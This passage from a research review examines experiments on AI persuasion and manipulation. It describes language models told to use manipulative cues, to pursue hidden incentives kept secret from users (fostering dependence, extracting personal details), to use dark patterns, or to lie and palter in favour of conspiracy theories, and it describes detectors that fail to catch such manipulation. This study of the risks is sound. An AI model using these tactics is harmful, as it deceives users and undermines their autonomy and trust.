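In the policy experiments, people considered a proposal such as letting police use live facial recognition or, in India, replacing farm subsidies with cash payments. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements. One sleep tablet worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% groggy the next morning. The other took 60 to 90 minutes and had few side effects.

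Everyone first rated their view from 0 to 100. About a third then read six cards that favoured one side, and the rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. Here, "explicit steering" means the prompt with instructions to use manipulative cues, and "non-explicit steering" means the milder prompt.

The researchers recorded four outcomes. A person's view could switch to the promoted side of the scale or, if it was already there, become much stronger. People could also agree to do something, such as sign a petition or consult an adviser, and they could give up or risk part of a cash bonus. The table gives each outcome's odds ratio compared with the cards, and the 95% confidence interval.

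| Subject | Outcome | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | View switched | 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35) | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) |
| Policy | View strengthened | 1.39 (1.12 to 1.73) | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) |
| Policy | Signed a petition | 1.25 (1.06 to 1.48) | 1.34 (1.13 to 1.58) |
| Policy | Donated | 1.25 (0.98 to 1.58) | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) |
| Finance | View switched | 3.05 (2.33 to 3.98) | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) |
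| Finance | View strengthened | 3.53 (2.71 to 4.61) | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) |
| Finance | Asked for an adviser | 1.16 (0.93 to 1.45) | 1.20 (0.96 to 1.49) |
| Finance | Invested the bonus | 1.38 (1.16 to 1.63) | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) |
| Health | View switched | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |
| Health | View strengthened | 0.73 (0.58 to 0.93) | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) |
| Health | Asked for an adviser | 1.05 (0.85 to 1.29) | 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) |
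| Health | Paid for a trial | 1.02 (0.77 to 1.36) | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

With either prompt, the model changed more views on policy and finance than the cards did. It had less effect on people's actions than on their views. For example, about 15% of people donated to a policy campaign after talking to the model with either prompt, compared with 12% after reading the cards.

The outcomes are also fairly crude, because a move from 49 to 51 on the scale counts as switching sides but a move from 10 to 45 does not. In the policy experiments, participants couldn't leave the browser window, so they couldn't look anything up. If false claims lose much of their effect when people can check them, this restriction would have made the model look more powerful than it would be in ordinary use.

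### Did the manipulative prompt work better?

Explicit and non-explicit steering usually did not differ significantly in effect. Explicit steering did significantly better in three of the 12 comparisons: strengthening views in finance, and both switching and strengthening views in health.

The manipulative prompt may still have had an effect in the other nine. Eleven of the 12 odds ratios are higher with explicit steering, and the other is a tie. The same people contributed to several outcomes, so this is weaker evidence than 11 separate experiments would be. In finance, 65% of people switched with explicit steering and 62% with non-explicit steering. With groups of about 500, the data are compatible with anything from a 3-point disadvantage to a 9-point advantage for explicit steering, and a few points might well matter to a company with millions of users.

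The comparison is also of more manipulation with less, since some people faced manipulative messages even without explicit steering. As noted earlier, cues appeared in 30.3% of the policy model's responses with explicit steering and 8.8% without. If the cues were spread at random, about 84% of five-response conversations with explicit steering would contain at least one, compared with 37% of those without. The true shares may be lower, because cues probably cluster in certain conversations.

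The researchers also ran the policy conversations with another language model playing the participant. Cues appeared in 64.5% of responses with explicit steering, 22.3% with non-explicit steering, and 1.9% when Gemini was only helping the simulated person decide. A goal alone therefore seems to make the model much more manipulative. The rates were more than double those with real people, so tests with simulated users may give a poor estimate of how a model treats real people.

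The prompts for non-explicit steering also banned invented facts, while those for explicit steering did not. So when explicit steering did better, the reason might have been the emotional tactics, the freedom to make things up, or both.

In health, the milder version strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did, the only case where talking to the model significantly reduced an effect. Participants rated that version 2.8 out of 5 for being knowledgeable, compared with 4.3 in policy, and found it more repetitive. The researchers suggest that Gemini's safety training on health may have made it follow its instructions closely. The supplements were also invented, so an honest model could add little to the description it had been given.

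With explicit steering, 55% of people switched supplements, compared with 41% without. This is the largest gap between the two prompts for any outcome, and it fits the idea that manipulation helps most when there are no honest arguments left. But the model could also have been more persuasive just because it was less dull. Participants rated it as more knowledgeable and less repetitive.

### What the cards leave out

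The health cards used vivid quotes from supposed focus groups ("Out cold in 15 minutes!"), while the finance cards summarised analysts' opinions. The percentages behind the odds ratios show how much this difference matters.

| Subject | Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | View switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy | View strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
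| Finance | View switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance | View strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health | View switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | View strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

With explicit steering, the model strengthened the preferences of 59% of people in health and 49% in finance. Yet its odds ratio against the cards is only 1.04 in health, compared with 4.76 in finance, because the cards worked so well in health and so badly in finance. Akbulut and colleagues describe the model as most effective in finance and least effective in health. That order might change with different cards, since they acknowledge that the cards may explain part of the difference.

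A more basic limitation of the cards is that they can't answer questions. Someone who talks to a model can ask what a fund invests in and have their objections answered, and they may also spend longer thinking about the decision than someone who reads a card. All of this could change their mind without any manipulation.

Suppose 45% of people would switch funds after talking to a neutral assistant, and 60% after talking to one that openly and honestly recommended the other fund. Conversation would then account for 10 points of the 30-point difference between the cards (35%) and explicit steering (65%), honest advocacy for 15, and manipulation for 5. The 45% and 60% are invented, and the real figures could be quite different. Researchers would have to add both kinds of assistant to the experiment to find them.

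### Why guilt and fear can look useless

Akbulut and colleagues found that people were more likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it maligned a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. Fewer people changed their minds in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, perhaps because the model used these appeals on people who were already resisting.

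This invented example shows how that could happen even if guilt makes everyone 5 points more likely to change their mind:

| Listeners | Changed their mind without guilt | Changed their mind with guilt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-minded | 126 of 180 (70%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Resistant | 20 of 100 (20%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| Everyone | 146 of 280 (52%) | 40 of 120 (33%) |

Guilt makes the model more persuasive with both kinds of listener, but it appears to make the model less persuasive overall because the model uses it mostly on people who are hard to persuade. The positive results could mislead in a similar way. It might be easier to malign someone when discussing certain policies, and people might change their minds most readily on those same policies. The researchers did not correct these results for the number of relationships they tested, so some could also be due to chance.

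To find out whether a cue works, researchers have to randomly assign who receives it. De Freitas and colleagues did this with companion chatbots' replies to people saying goodbye, and replies that used guilt made no measurable difference. This result may not apply to policy decisions, because weighing up a policy is very different from wanting to end a chat.

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 tests. In policy and health, for example, they were more likely to commit to an action, although fewer of them strengthened their views. Because the tests pooled people from the different conditions, they can't show whether the model manipulated one group more easily than another. The differences are still a good reason not to assume that results from British and American participants apply everywhere.

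### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK each discuss a question with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. Participants chose a question they might realistically ask, on subjects such as careers, money, privacy, health or relationships. The experiment is known as PUPPET, after the researchers' classification of manipulative tactics.

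Some versions of the model had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making the user dependent on it, getting them to spend money or extracting personal details. In the researchers' example, a user says they feel alone, and the model offers to be the one place they come to. Other versions had a "prosocial" hidden incentive, such as encouraging the user to find support offline. The model had to keep either kind of incentive secret. Before each reply, the researchers offered the model three randomly chosen tactics, and it could use one or none.

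In half of the groups, the model was also personalised, with access to the participant's answers about their personality, values and background. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated from 0 to 100 a statement related to the hidden incentive. The table gives the average change, where a positive number means movement towards the incentive.

| Hidden incentive | Generic model | Personalised model |
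| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Prosocial | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| None | 3.5 | −0.5 |

Harmful incentives moved people by about 10 points, a little under half a standard deviation, while prosocial ones didn't reliably move them. Shen and colleagues say the moral direction of the incentive drives the effect, but they also give a simpler explanation. Many people probably agreed with the prosocial statements from the start, which left little room for them to agree more. This could account for the difference even if GPT-4o is no better at promoting harmful causes than prosocial ones.

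The paper reports an average change of 5.8 points across the four groups with a hidden incentive, compared with 1.4 for the two groups without one. The 5.8 is hard to reconcile with the separate averages, which imply about 4.2 if the groups were of similar size. The results for harmful incentives are clearer and more relevant, because the combined figure mixes two kinds of incentive that had very different effects.

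Personalisation made no significant difference. The model did use the profiles it was given, since human raters scored the personalised conversations 3.8 out of 5 for personalisation and the generic ones 2.0. The researchers suggest that a modern model already adapts so well to what people say that a profile adds little. That is plausible for a chat of ten exchanges, but a profile built over months of conversation might be more useful than one based on a questionnaire.

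The main weakness is that the outcome is a slider rating, and agreeing more strongly that a paid product is worthwhile is not the same as buying it. Ratings also moved in both directions. The average change, ignoring direction, was almost 16 points, and the hidden incentive accounts for only part of that.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people, and again found an average change of about 16 points. They take this as evidence that the effect isn't specific to GPT-4o. But that average counts movement towards the hidden incentive and movement away from it alike, and 115 people divided among six groups are too few to check the main result.

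Shen and colleagues also applied existing methods for detecting manipulation to their conversations, but none of the scores correlated well with how far people's beliefs moved. This also suggests that counting manipulative language is a poor way to predict influence, and unlike the Gemini results, this evidence comes from ordinary requests for advice. Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each person's final rating directly. The best correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.46, so the predictions accounted for about a fifth of the variation.

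### Does noticing manipulation protect people?

Sabour and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that exposing a chatbot's hidden objective would protect people from it. They didn't ask participants whether the chatbot had an ulterior motive, but some mentioned one anyway. In the financial group, 13.2% did so after talking to the model with a hidden objective, and 28.9% when the model also had the list of tactics. Yet bad choices were about equally common with both models, and most people who talked to either one still described it as helpful.

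People made these comments afterwards, and those who noticed may have resisted while others gave in more. *AI Watchdog* tests the question more directly by measuring separately whether people recognised a tactic and whether they went along with it.

In that experiment, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and to research a presentation about social media. At ten points, the chatbot had instructions to use a dark pattern, such as praising the user insincerely or claiming to remember the smell of fresh bread. After each one, the participant had to make a choice. In one case, the chatbot praised a hotel at length and described another in one plain sentence, although the first hotel cost more and had lower ratings. Participants could follow links to check the prices and ratings.

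Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% of them never flagged a single dark pattern. One group had no protection. The other four had a separate program, represented by a cartoon dog, which worked in one of these ways:

- It explained the dark patterns before the conversation.
- It explained them beforehand and had people write an example.
- It barked during the conversation when it detected a dark pattern, and people could dismiss the warning.
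- It barked during the conversation, and people had to write a reply before continuing.

Without protection, people followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative suggestions. With the warning they could dismiss, they followed 53.7%, the only significant reduction. The researchers had predicted that making people reply to each warning would work best, but that group followed 63.0%. With about 30 people in each group, it isn't clear whether the written reply weakened the warning.

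The successful warning didn't lead people to flag more messages or report greater awareness afterwards. People also flagged some dark patterns more often than others without resisting them much more. They flagged flattery only 4% of the time and followed 77% of the suggestions that came with it. They flagged false claims to human experience 14% of the time but still followed 73% of those suggestions. A person can still want to visit a bakery after noticing that the chatbot falsely claimed to remember the smell of bread.

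Every group met the same dark patterns, so the measure doesn't show how many of the suggestions people would have accepted from an honest chatbot. If they would have accepted 50%, manipulation added about 22 points and the warning removed 18 of them, which is most of the effect. If they would have accepted 70%, manipulation added almost nothing, and the warning mainly put people off suggestions they would have accepted anyway.

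*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface, DISARM, that gives users much more information. It labels the tactic in a chatbot's message, highlights the words that convey it, explains how it might work on the reader and identifies the hidden incentive behind it. It also tracks these across the conversation. The team, which overlaps with the one behind PUPPET, tested DISARM on 488 people who asked for advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective.

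People who saw the disclosures moved 78% less towards the model's objective than people who didn't. At that rate, a 10-point shift like the one in PUPPET would shrink to about 2 points. They also considered the model's advice more biased and less actionable, and the model less ethical and less reliable. The researchers identified 16 ways users responded to the model, including trying to resist it and trying to control how it behaved.

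This seems at odds with *AI Watchdog*, where recognising a tactic had so little effect. One likely reason for the difference is that DISARM also reveals what the tactic is for. Knowing that the chatbot is trying to make you dependent on it helps you judge its advice much more than knowing only that a message contains flattery, which can accompany good advice or bad. In a small study of an early version of DISARM, one participant said they had felt the chatbot "trying to push me, but I didn't know how" until the labels made it clearer.

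In the early version, people also rarely opened a detailed panel that listed every tactic used so far, because it was too much to read mid-conversation. When the chatbot's manipulation was obvious, they saw little reason to look at the explanations. The researchers therefore simplified the interface and made the chatbot subtler before the main experiment.

Part of the 78% may come from how people answered the final question. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may not want to admit that it changed their mind. A test with real purchases or donations would help rule this out.

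It would also be hard to provide such good information outside an experiment. The researchers gave the chatbot its hidden objective, but a program monitoring a commercial assistant would have to infer any hidden objective from the text, which Jiang and colleagues found difficult for both people and detectors. Even the tactics are open to dispute, since two trained annotators labelling messages with the PUPPET categories chose the same tactic only 55% of the time.

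Every participant in the DISARM experiment was talking to a manipulative model, so distrusting it was the right response. On a real service, most conversations would probably be harmless, so even an accurate detector would produce many false alarms. If people responded to false alarms with the same distrust, they would ignore good advice from an honest assistant.

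## How persuasive are models beside skilled people, and does dishonesty help?

The experiments with hidden objectives compared chatbots with other chatbots or with written material, so they don't show whether a skilled person would have been just as persuasive. When researchers compared models with champion debaters and professional canvassers, the models were more persuasive. This seems to be mainly because they gave people more information, some of it false.

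### Models against experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a proposal about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Some talked to a model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, instructed to argue with facts and evidence. Others talked to a human persuader, and a control group chatted with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

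Compared with the control group, the models moved people by about 13 points. The human persuaders came from four groups:

| Human persuaders | Preparation and pay | Shift they caused (points) | Models' lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary online survey workers | No preparation; £12 an hour and a £10 bonus for the best tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament; £24 an hour and prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
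| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research; £30 an hour and the same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics; £140 an hour and the same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which proposals everyone would argue for, so the topics should have suited them. A typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations for various causes.

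Among people who started out against a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

The researchers found little sign that these averages hid a few exceptionally persuasive people. Of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, the best had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the models' average in those experiments. Each person held only about 8 to 25 conversations, so the individual estimates are rough, and the researchers' main method pulled them towards the group average. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly higher than the models' average. If all the persuaders had been exactly as good as the models, chance would have produced about 16 such estimates.

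### Coaching the experts and slowing the models

Chess and Go players have improved by studying programs that beat them, so Hackenburg and colleagues invited 43 of the debaters back to try the same thing. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written.

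After the coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from chance (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The models' effect was still 4.1 points larger.

The researchers also made some of the models send shorter messages and reply more slowly. In the first experiment, the debaters had averaged 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds to reply, while the models averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. The restricted models wrote about 55 words per message and waited about 92 seconds. The coached debaters were about as persuasive as these models, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

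So the models' lead depends on how much they can write in a given time, and per word they were no more persuasive than a well-prepared expert. That parity matters little in practice, because nobody who uses a model to persuade people has a reason to slow it down. But the chat software also held back the human persuaders, who couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply, as a canvasser with a file of stock answers could. The gap might be smaller without those restrictions.

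It might also be smaller, or disappear, when the persuader and the listener know each other. All the persuaders in these experiments were strangers to their listeners, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages from friends can be unusually effective.

### Donations and lasting effects

The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The model had instructions to explain concretely what individual donations achieve.

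Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence. The model's effect was more than three times as large, but the difference was only about 15 pence per person. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the model than with the canvassers, and the average donor gave about 13 pence more. Participants gave from a bonus they had just received from the researchers, and people may be more careful with £50 of their own money.

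In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again. Most participants in the policy conversations answered about ten months after those conversations. The models' effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also gave participants in the donation experiment a new £1 bonus, about four and a half months after the first, and found no remaining effect from either the model or the canvassers. A single conversation therefore has a small lasting effect at best, although these experiments don't show what happens when people talk to the same model every day.

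### An earlier review that found parity

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven earlier studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between models and people. On average, the models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because the review covers older models and a different kind of persuasion. Its search ended in May 2025, and the newest model it includes is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five of its 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In seven of the 12, people read a single message instead of having a conversation, so the model couldn't answer their objections or add more evidence.

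This explanation is plausible, but the review provides only weak support for it. When Hölbling and colleagues looked at format alone, models did not have a significantly larger advantage in conversations than in single messages. The difference was significant when they also accounted for the topic and the model, but they warn that 12 comparisons are too few for an analysis with that many factors. About three-quarters of the variation in the results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average of 0.02 doesn't describe any particular model or setting well.

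### How information produces the effect

A model writes more than a person can in the same time, so it makes more claims that could be checked, such as statistics, dates and research findings. People who are given more of these claims change their minds more.

Several results from the expert comparison fit this explanation. Slowing the models cut their claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants then rated their partner's arguments about 12 points weaker out of 100 and felt they had learned about 12 points less, while their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between models and people.

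In 71% of their conversations, human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on information. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on information, and they were 6 points less persuasive than the models' conversations.

None of this proves that people were persuaded by the claims themselves, because slowing the models changed the length, speed and content of their messages at the same time. A long message that arrives instantly may also work by giving people less time to think of objections, or by making a case look strong just because it has many parts.

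Some of the same researchers had already examined what makes a model persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK, varying the models, their training and their instructions.

| What changed | Gain in persuasive effect (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| A later version of GPT-4o, similar in scale but with different post-training | 3.5 |
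| Picking the reply that a second model predicted would persuade best (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Post-training is the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable chatbot. The two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart, differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. That estimate assumes the trend continues well beyond the models they tested. Among the companies' own finished models, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive.

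The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that people can download and run themselves, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. It raised the effect of proprietary models by only about 0.6 points. Training models to imitate successful conversations made no significant difference.

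Models told to use facts were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade. Some techniques that political campaigners value did worse than the simple instruction, including "deep canvassing", in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions they tested, and 75% among the companies' own models.

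The small benefit from personal information is consistent with the PUPPET experiment, where personalising a model with a hidden incentive made no significant difference. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear benefit from interaction, whereas in the study of 19 models a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Those conversations contained much more text, so part of their advantage may have come from length.

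Facts also seem to matter when people choose between politicians. In a study published in Nature, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had a model argue for a candidate before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They instructed it to be respectful and fact-based, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the study. The model moved a candidate's opponents more than it strengthened supporters' views, and it was more persuasive with policy and evidence than with the candidate's personality. About six minutes with a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*.

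Participants in the voter study knew that the model would try to persuade them, so its influence didn't depend on hiding this. They might have been persuaded more if they had thought it was neutral.

### Arguing back less

People may also resist a machine less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's view.

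People who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants said that an AI is harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its position was fixed or that it couldn't really hold an opinion. Tomaino concludes that people see little point in arguing with a machine, and that not defending their own view makes them more open to the other one.

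The experimenters controlled what people believed about their partner, so that belief probably caused the difference in persuasion. It is less certain that the belief worked by making people argue back less, since they may also consider an AI better informed or less biased. The effect also can't fully explain why the models beat the debaters, because Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants which partners were machines. Some participants may have guessed from the speed of the replies, since a model can write 300 words in under a second. In ordinary use, people know they are talking to a chatbot, so their reluctance to argue could add to the effect of the information it gives.

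### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. They used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims and rated 81% accurate overall. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Overall, it was about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older version.

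The researchers estimated that a model combining all the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate. In the voter study, models also made inaccurate claims despite their instructions, and made more of them when arguing for right-wing candidates in all three countries.

AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* warns against concluding from this that false claims are more persuasive. It suggests that a model asked for more and more evidence may run out of reliable facts. The inaccuracy would then be a by-product of trying to say more.

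The researchers tested whether dishonesty helps by telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information. It became no more persuasive, and if anything slightly less. But the share of its claims that were inaccurate rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment hardly tested the effect of lying. Across all the conditions, models that made more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, which is a better reason to doubt that falsehood helps.

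In the comparison with human experts, too, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. This may be because participants couldn't tell which claims were false. Their ratings of whether their partner had lied or made things up were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

Few people can check 37 claims during a 14-minute chat, so persuasion that relies on that many claims is harder to call rational. A model could give someone a list of accurate, relevant facts and still persuade them mostly by the list's length.

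### Truth and lies in a quiz

Measuring what dishonesty adds requires comparing honest and dishonest persuasion directly, as Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) did with a ten-question quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and most had a chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money by persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful, and they weren't allowed to look anything up.

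| Chat partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised that score by 12 percentage points when it was truthful and lowered it by 15 when it wasn't. Both effects were larger than those of the human persuaders.

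Truthful persuasion changed a larger share of the answers it could change than lying did. People on their own got about 30% of answers wrong, and truthful persuasion corrected about two-fifths of those. Deceptive persuasion spoiled about a fifth of the answers they would have got right, as it is harder to mislead people about things they already know. Lying may look more powerful here because there were more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct.

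Deception also became less effective as the quiz went on. When Claude argued for wrong answers, the share of people who followed it fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, but there was no significant fall when it argued for right answers. After people saw through one of Claude's deceptions, they followed its later suggestions less often. This supports the earlier prediction that manipulation loses its advantage when people can compare a speaker's advice with what they know, although human persuaders showed no such decline.

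Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude was more persuasive than people partly because it sounded more certain, using more words such as "completely" and "totally". That explanation doesn't seem to hold generally. In the comparison with debaters and canvassers, models used such words less than people did and were still more persuasive. A second model in the quiz research, DeepSeek v3, also used them heavily but was not significantly more persuasive than people overall.

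### Promoting conspiracy theories

It should be harder to argue for a conspiracy theory than for a wrong quiz answer. A wrong answer may sound as likely as the right one, but there is usually a lot of evidence against a conspiracy theory. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, and the person rated it again. The researchers checked the theories and classified 91% as false.

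| Model and instructions | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, allowed to lie | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, allowed to lie | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |
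| Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to lie | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4, allowed to lie | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, allowed to lie | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88.6% |

Models that could lie raised belief in the theories about as well as they lowered it. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them, and considered the model about equally unbiased whichever side it argued. The participants had chosen theories they half believed, so a model that argued for one was partly agreeing with them.

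Very large changes were more common when the model argued against a theory than when it argued for one, an advantage for the truth that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points towards disbelief, while 7% moved that far towards belief.

Gemini made the largest share of false claims but raised belief less than Claude, which made fewer than half as many. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence about whether false claims help persuade people. The results for standard GPT-4o are stronger evidence because the researchers changed only the model's instructions. When they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it became about 60% less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but its effectiveness at arguing against them hardly changed.

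The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of conversations, the model stopped arguing for the theory and often argued against it after setting out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model still argued for the theory but raised belief by only roughly 7.6 points, 64% of its earlier effect. By a rough calculation, weaker arguments account for about 4 points of the drop in persuasion, and the conversations where the model didn't argue for the theory account for another 3.

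This is the closest so far to the comparison missing from the experiments with hidden objectives, where no model had to promote the bad option honestly. It is imperfect because the researchers recruited people for the two versions of GPT-4o separately instead of assigning them at random, and they did not preregister the experiment with the accuracy instruction. The model may also have argued mainly for theories with some real evidence behind them.

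Together with the political experiments, these results suggest that seemingly honest information accounts for most of the persuasion, and that lying matters most when the goal is a false belief. A model can usually find enough true things to say in favor of a tax policy, but it soon runs short of them when arguing for a false conspiracy theory, and the facts it does find may contradict the theory. This fits the earlier prediction that manipulation helps most when the facts are against the goal. But the experiments compared false claims with accurate ones and did not isolate guilt, fear or pressure, so they provide little evidence about manipulation that doesn't rely on false information.

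A model can be accurate without being honest. When GPT-4o had to be accurate, it still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points on average. Costello and colleagues think it did this by paltering, which means picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context. When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, the most accurate quarter of its conversations still raised belief by about 11 points.

Safeguards can go further than an instruction to be accurate. All the models in the fourth experiment had permission to invent evidence, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theory it was supposed to promote, so belief fell by 14 points. Claude, Gemini and Grok tried to promote the theories in about nine out of ten conversations, so developers apparently have to build in this resistance deliberately.

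People were also more cautious about what they would say in public than about what they believed. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. When a model argued against a theory, the proportion of people who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for a theory, that proportion rose by only about 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant.

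Corrections worked well too. After the first experiment, the researchers told everyone who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory that the AI might have lied to them. A second model then rebutted the first model's false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. This correction came within minutes, from a model that had the full transcript and the first model's instructions. People misled by a chatbot at home would first have to suspect that something was wrong, and the participants in these experiments were poor at noticing that.

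## Do the effects survive outside the laboratory?

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), people chose what to talk about. Over eight weeks, a chatbot that quietly argued against its users' views on an economic policy moved those views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their views on the same policy moved those views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

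### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

The team built an app that worked much like ChatGPT, with web search and voice input, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For the first four weeks, people got used to the app by doing tasks such as planning trips, and their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

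- **Stealth:** the system prompt told the chatbot to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening.
- **Control:** the chatbot had no such instruction.
- **Single conversation:** people used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

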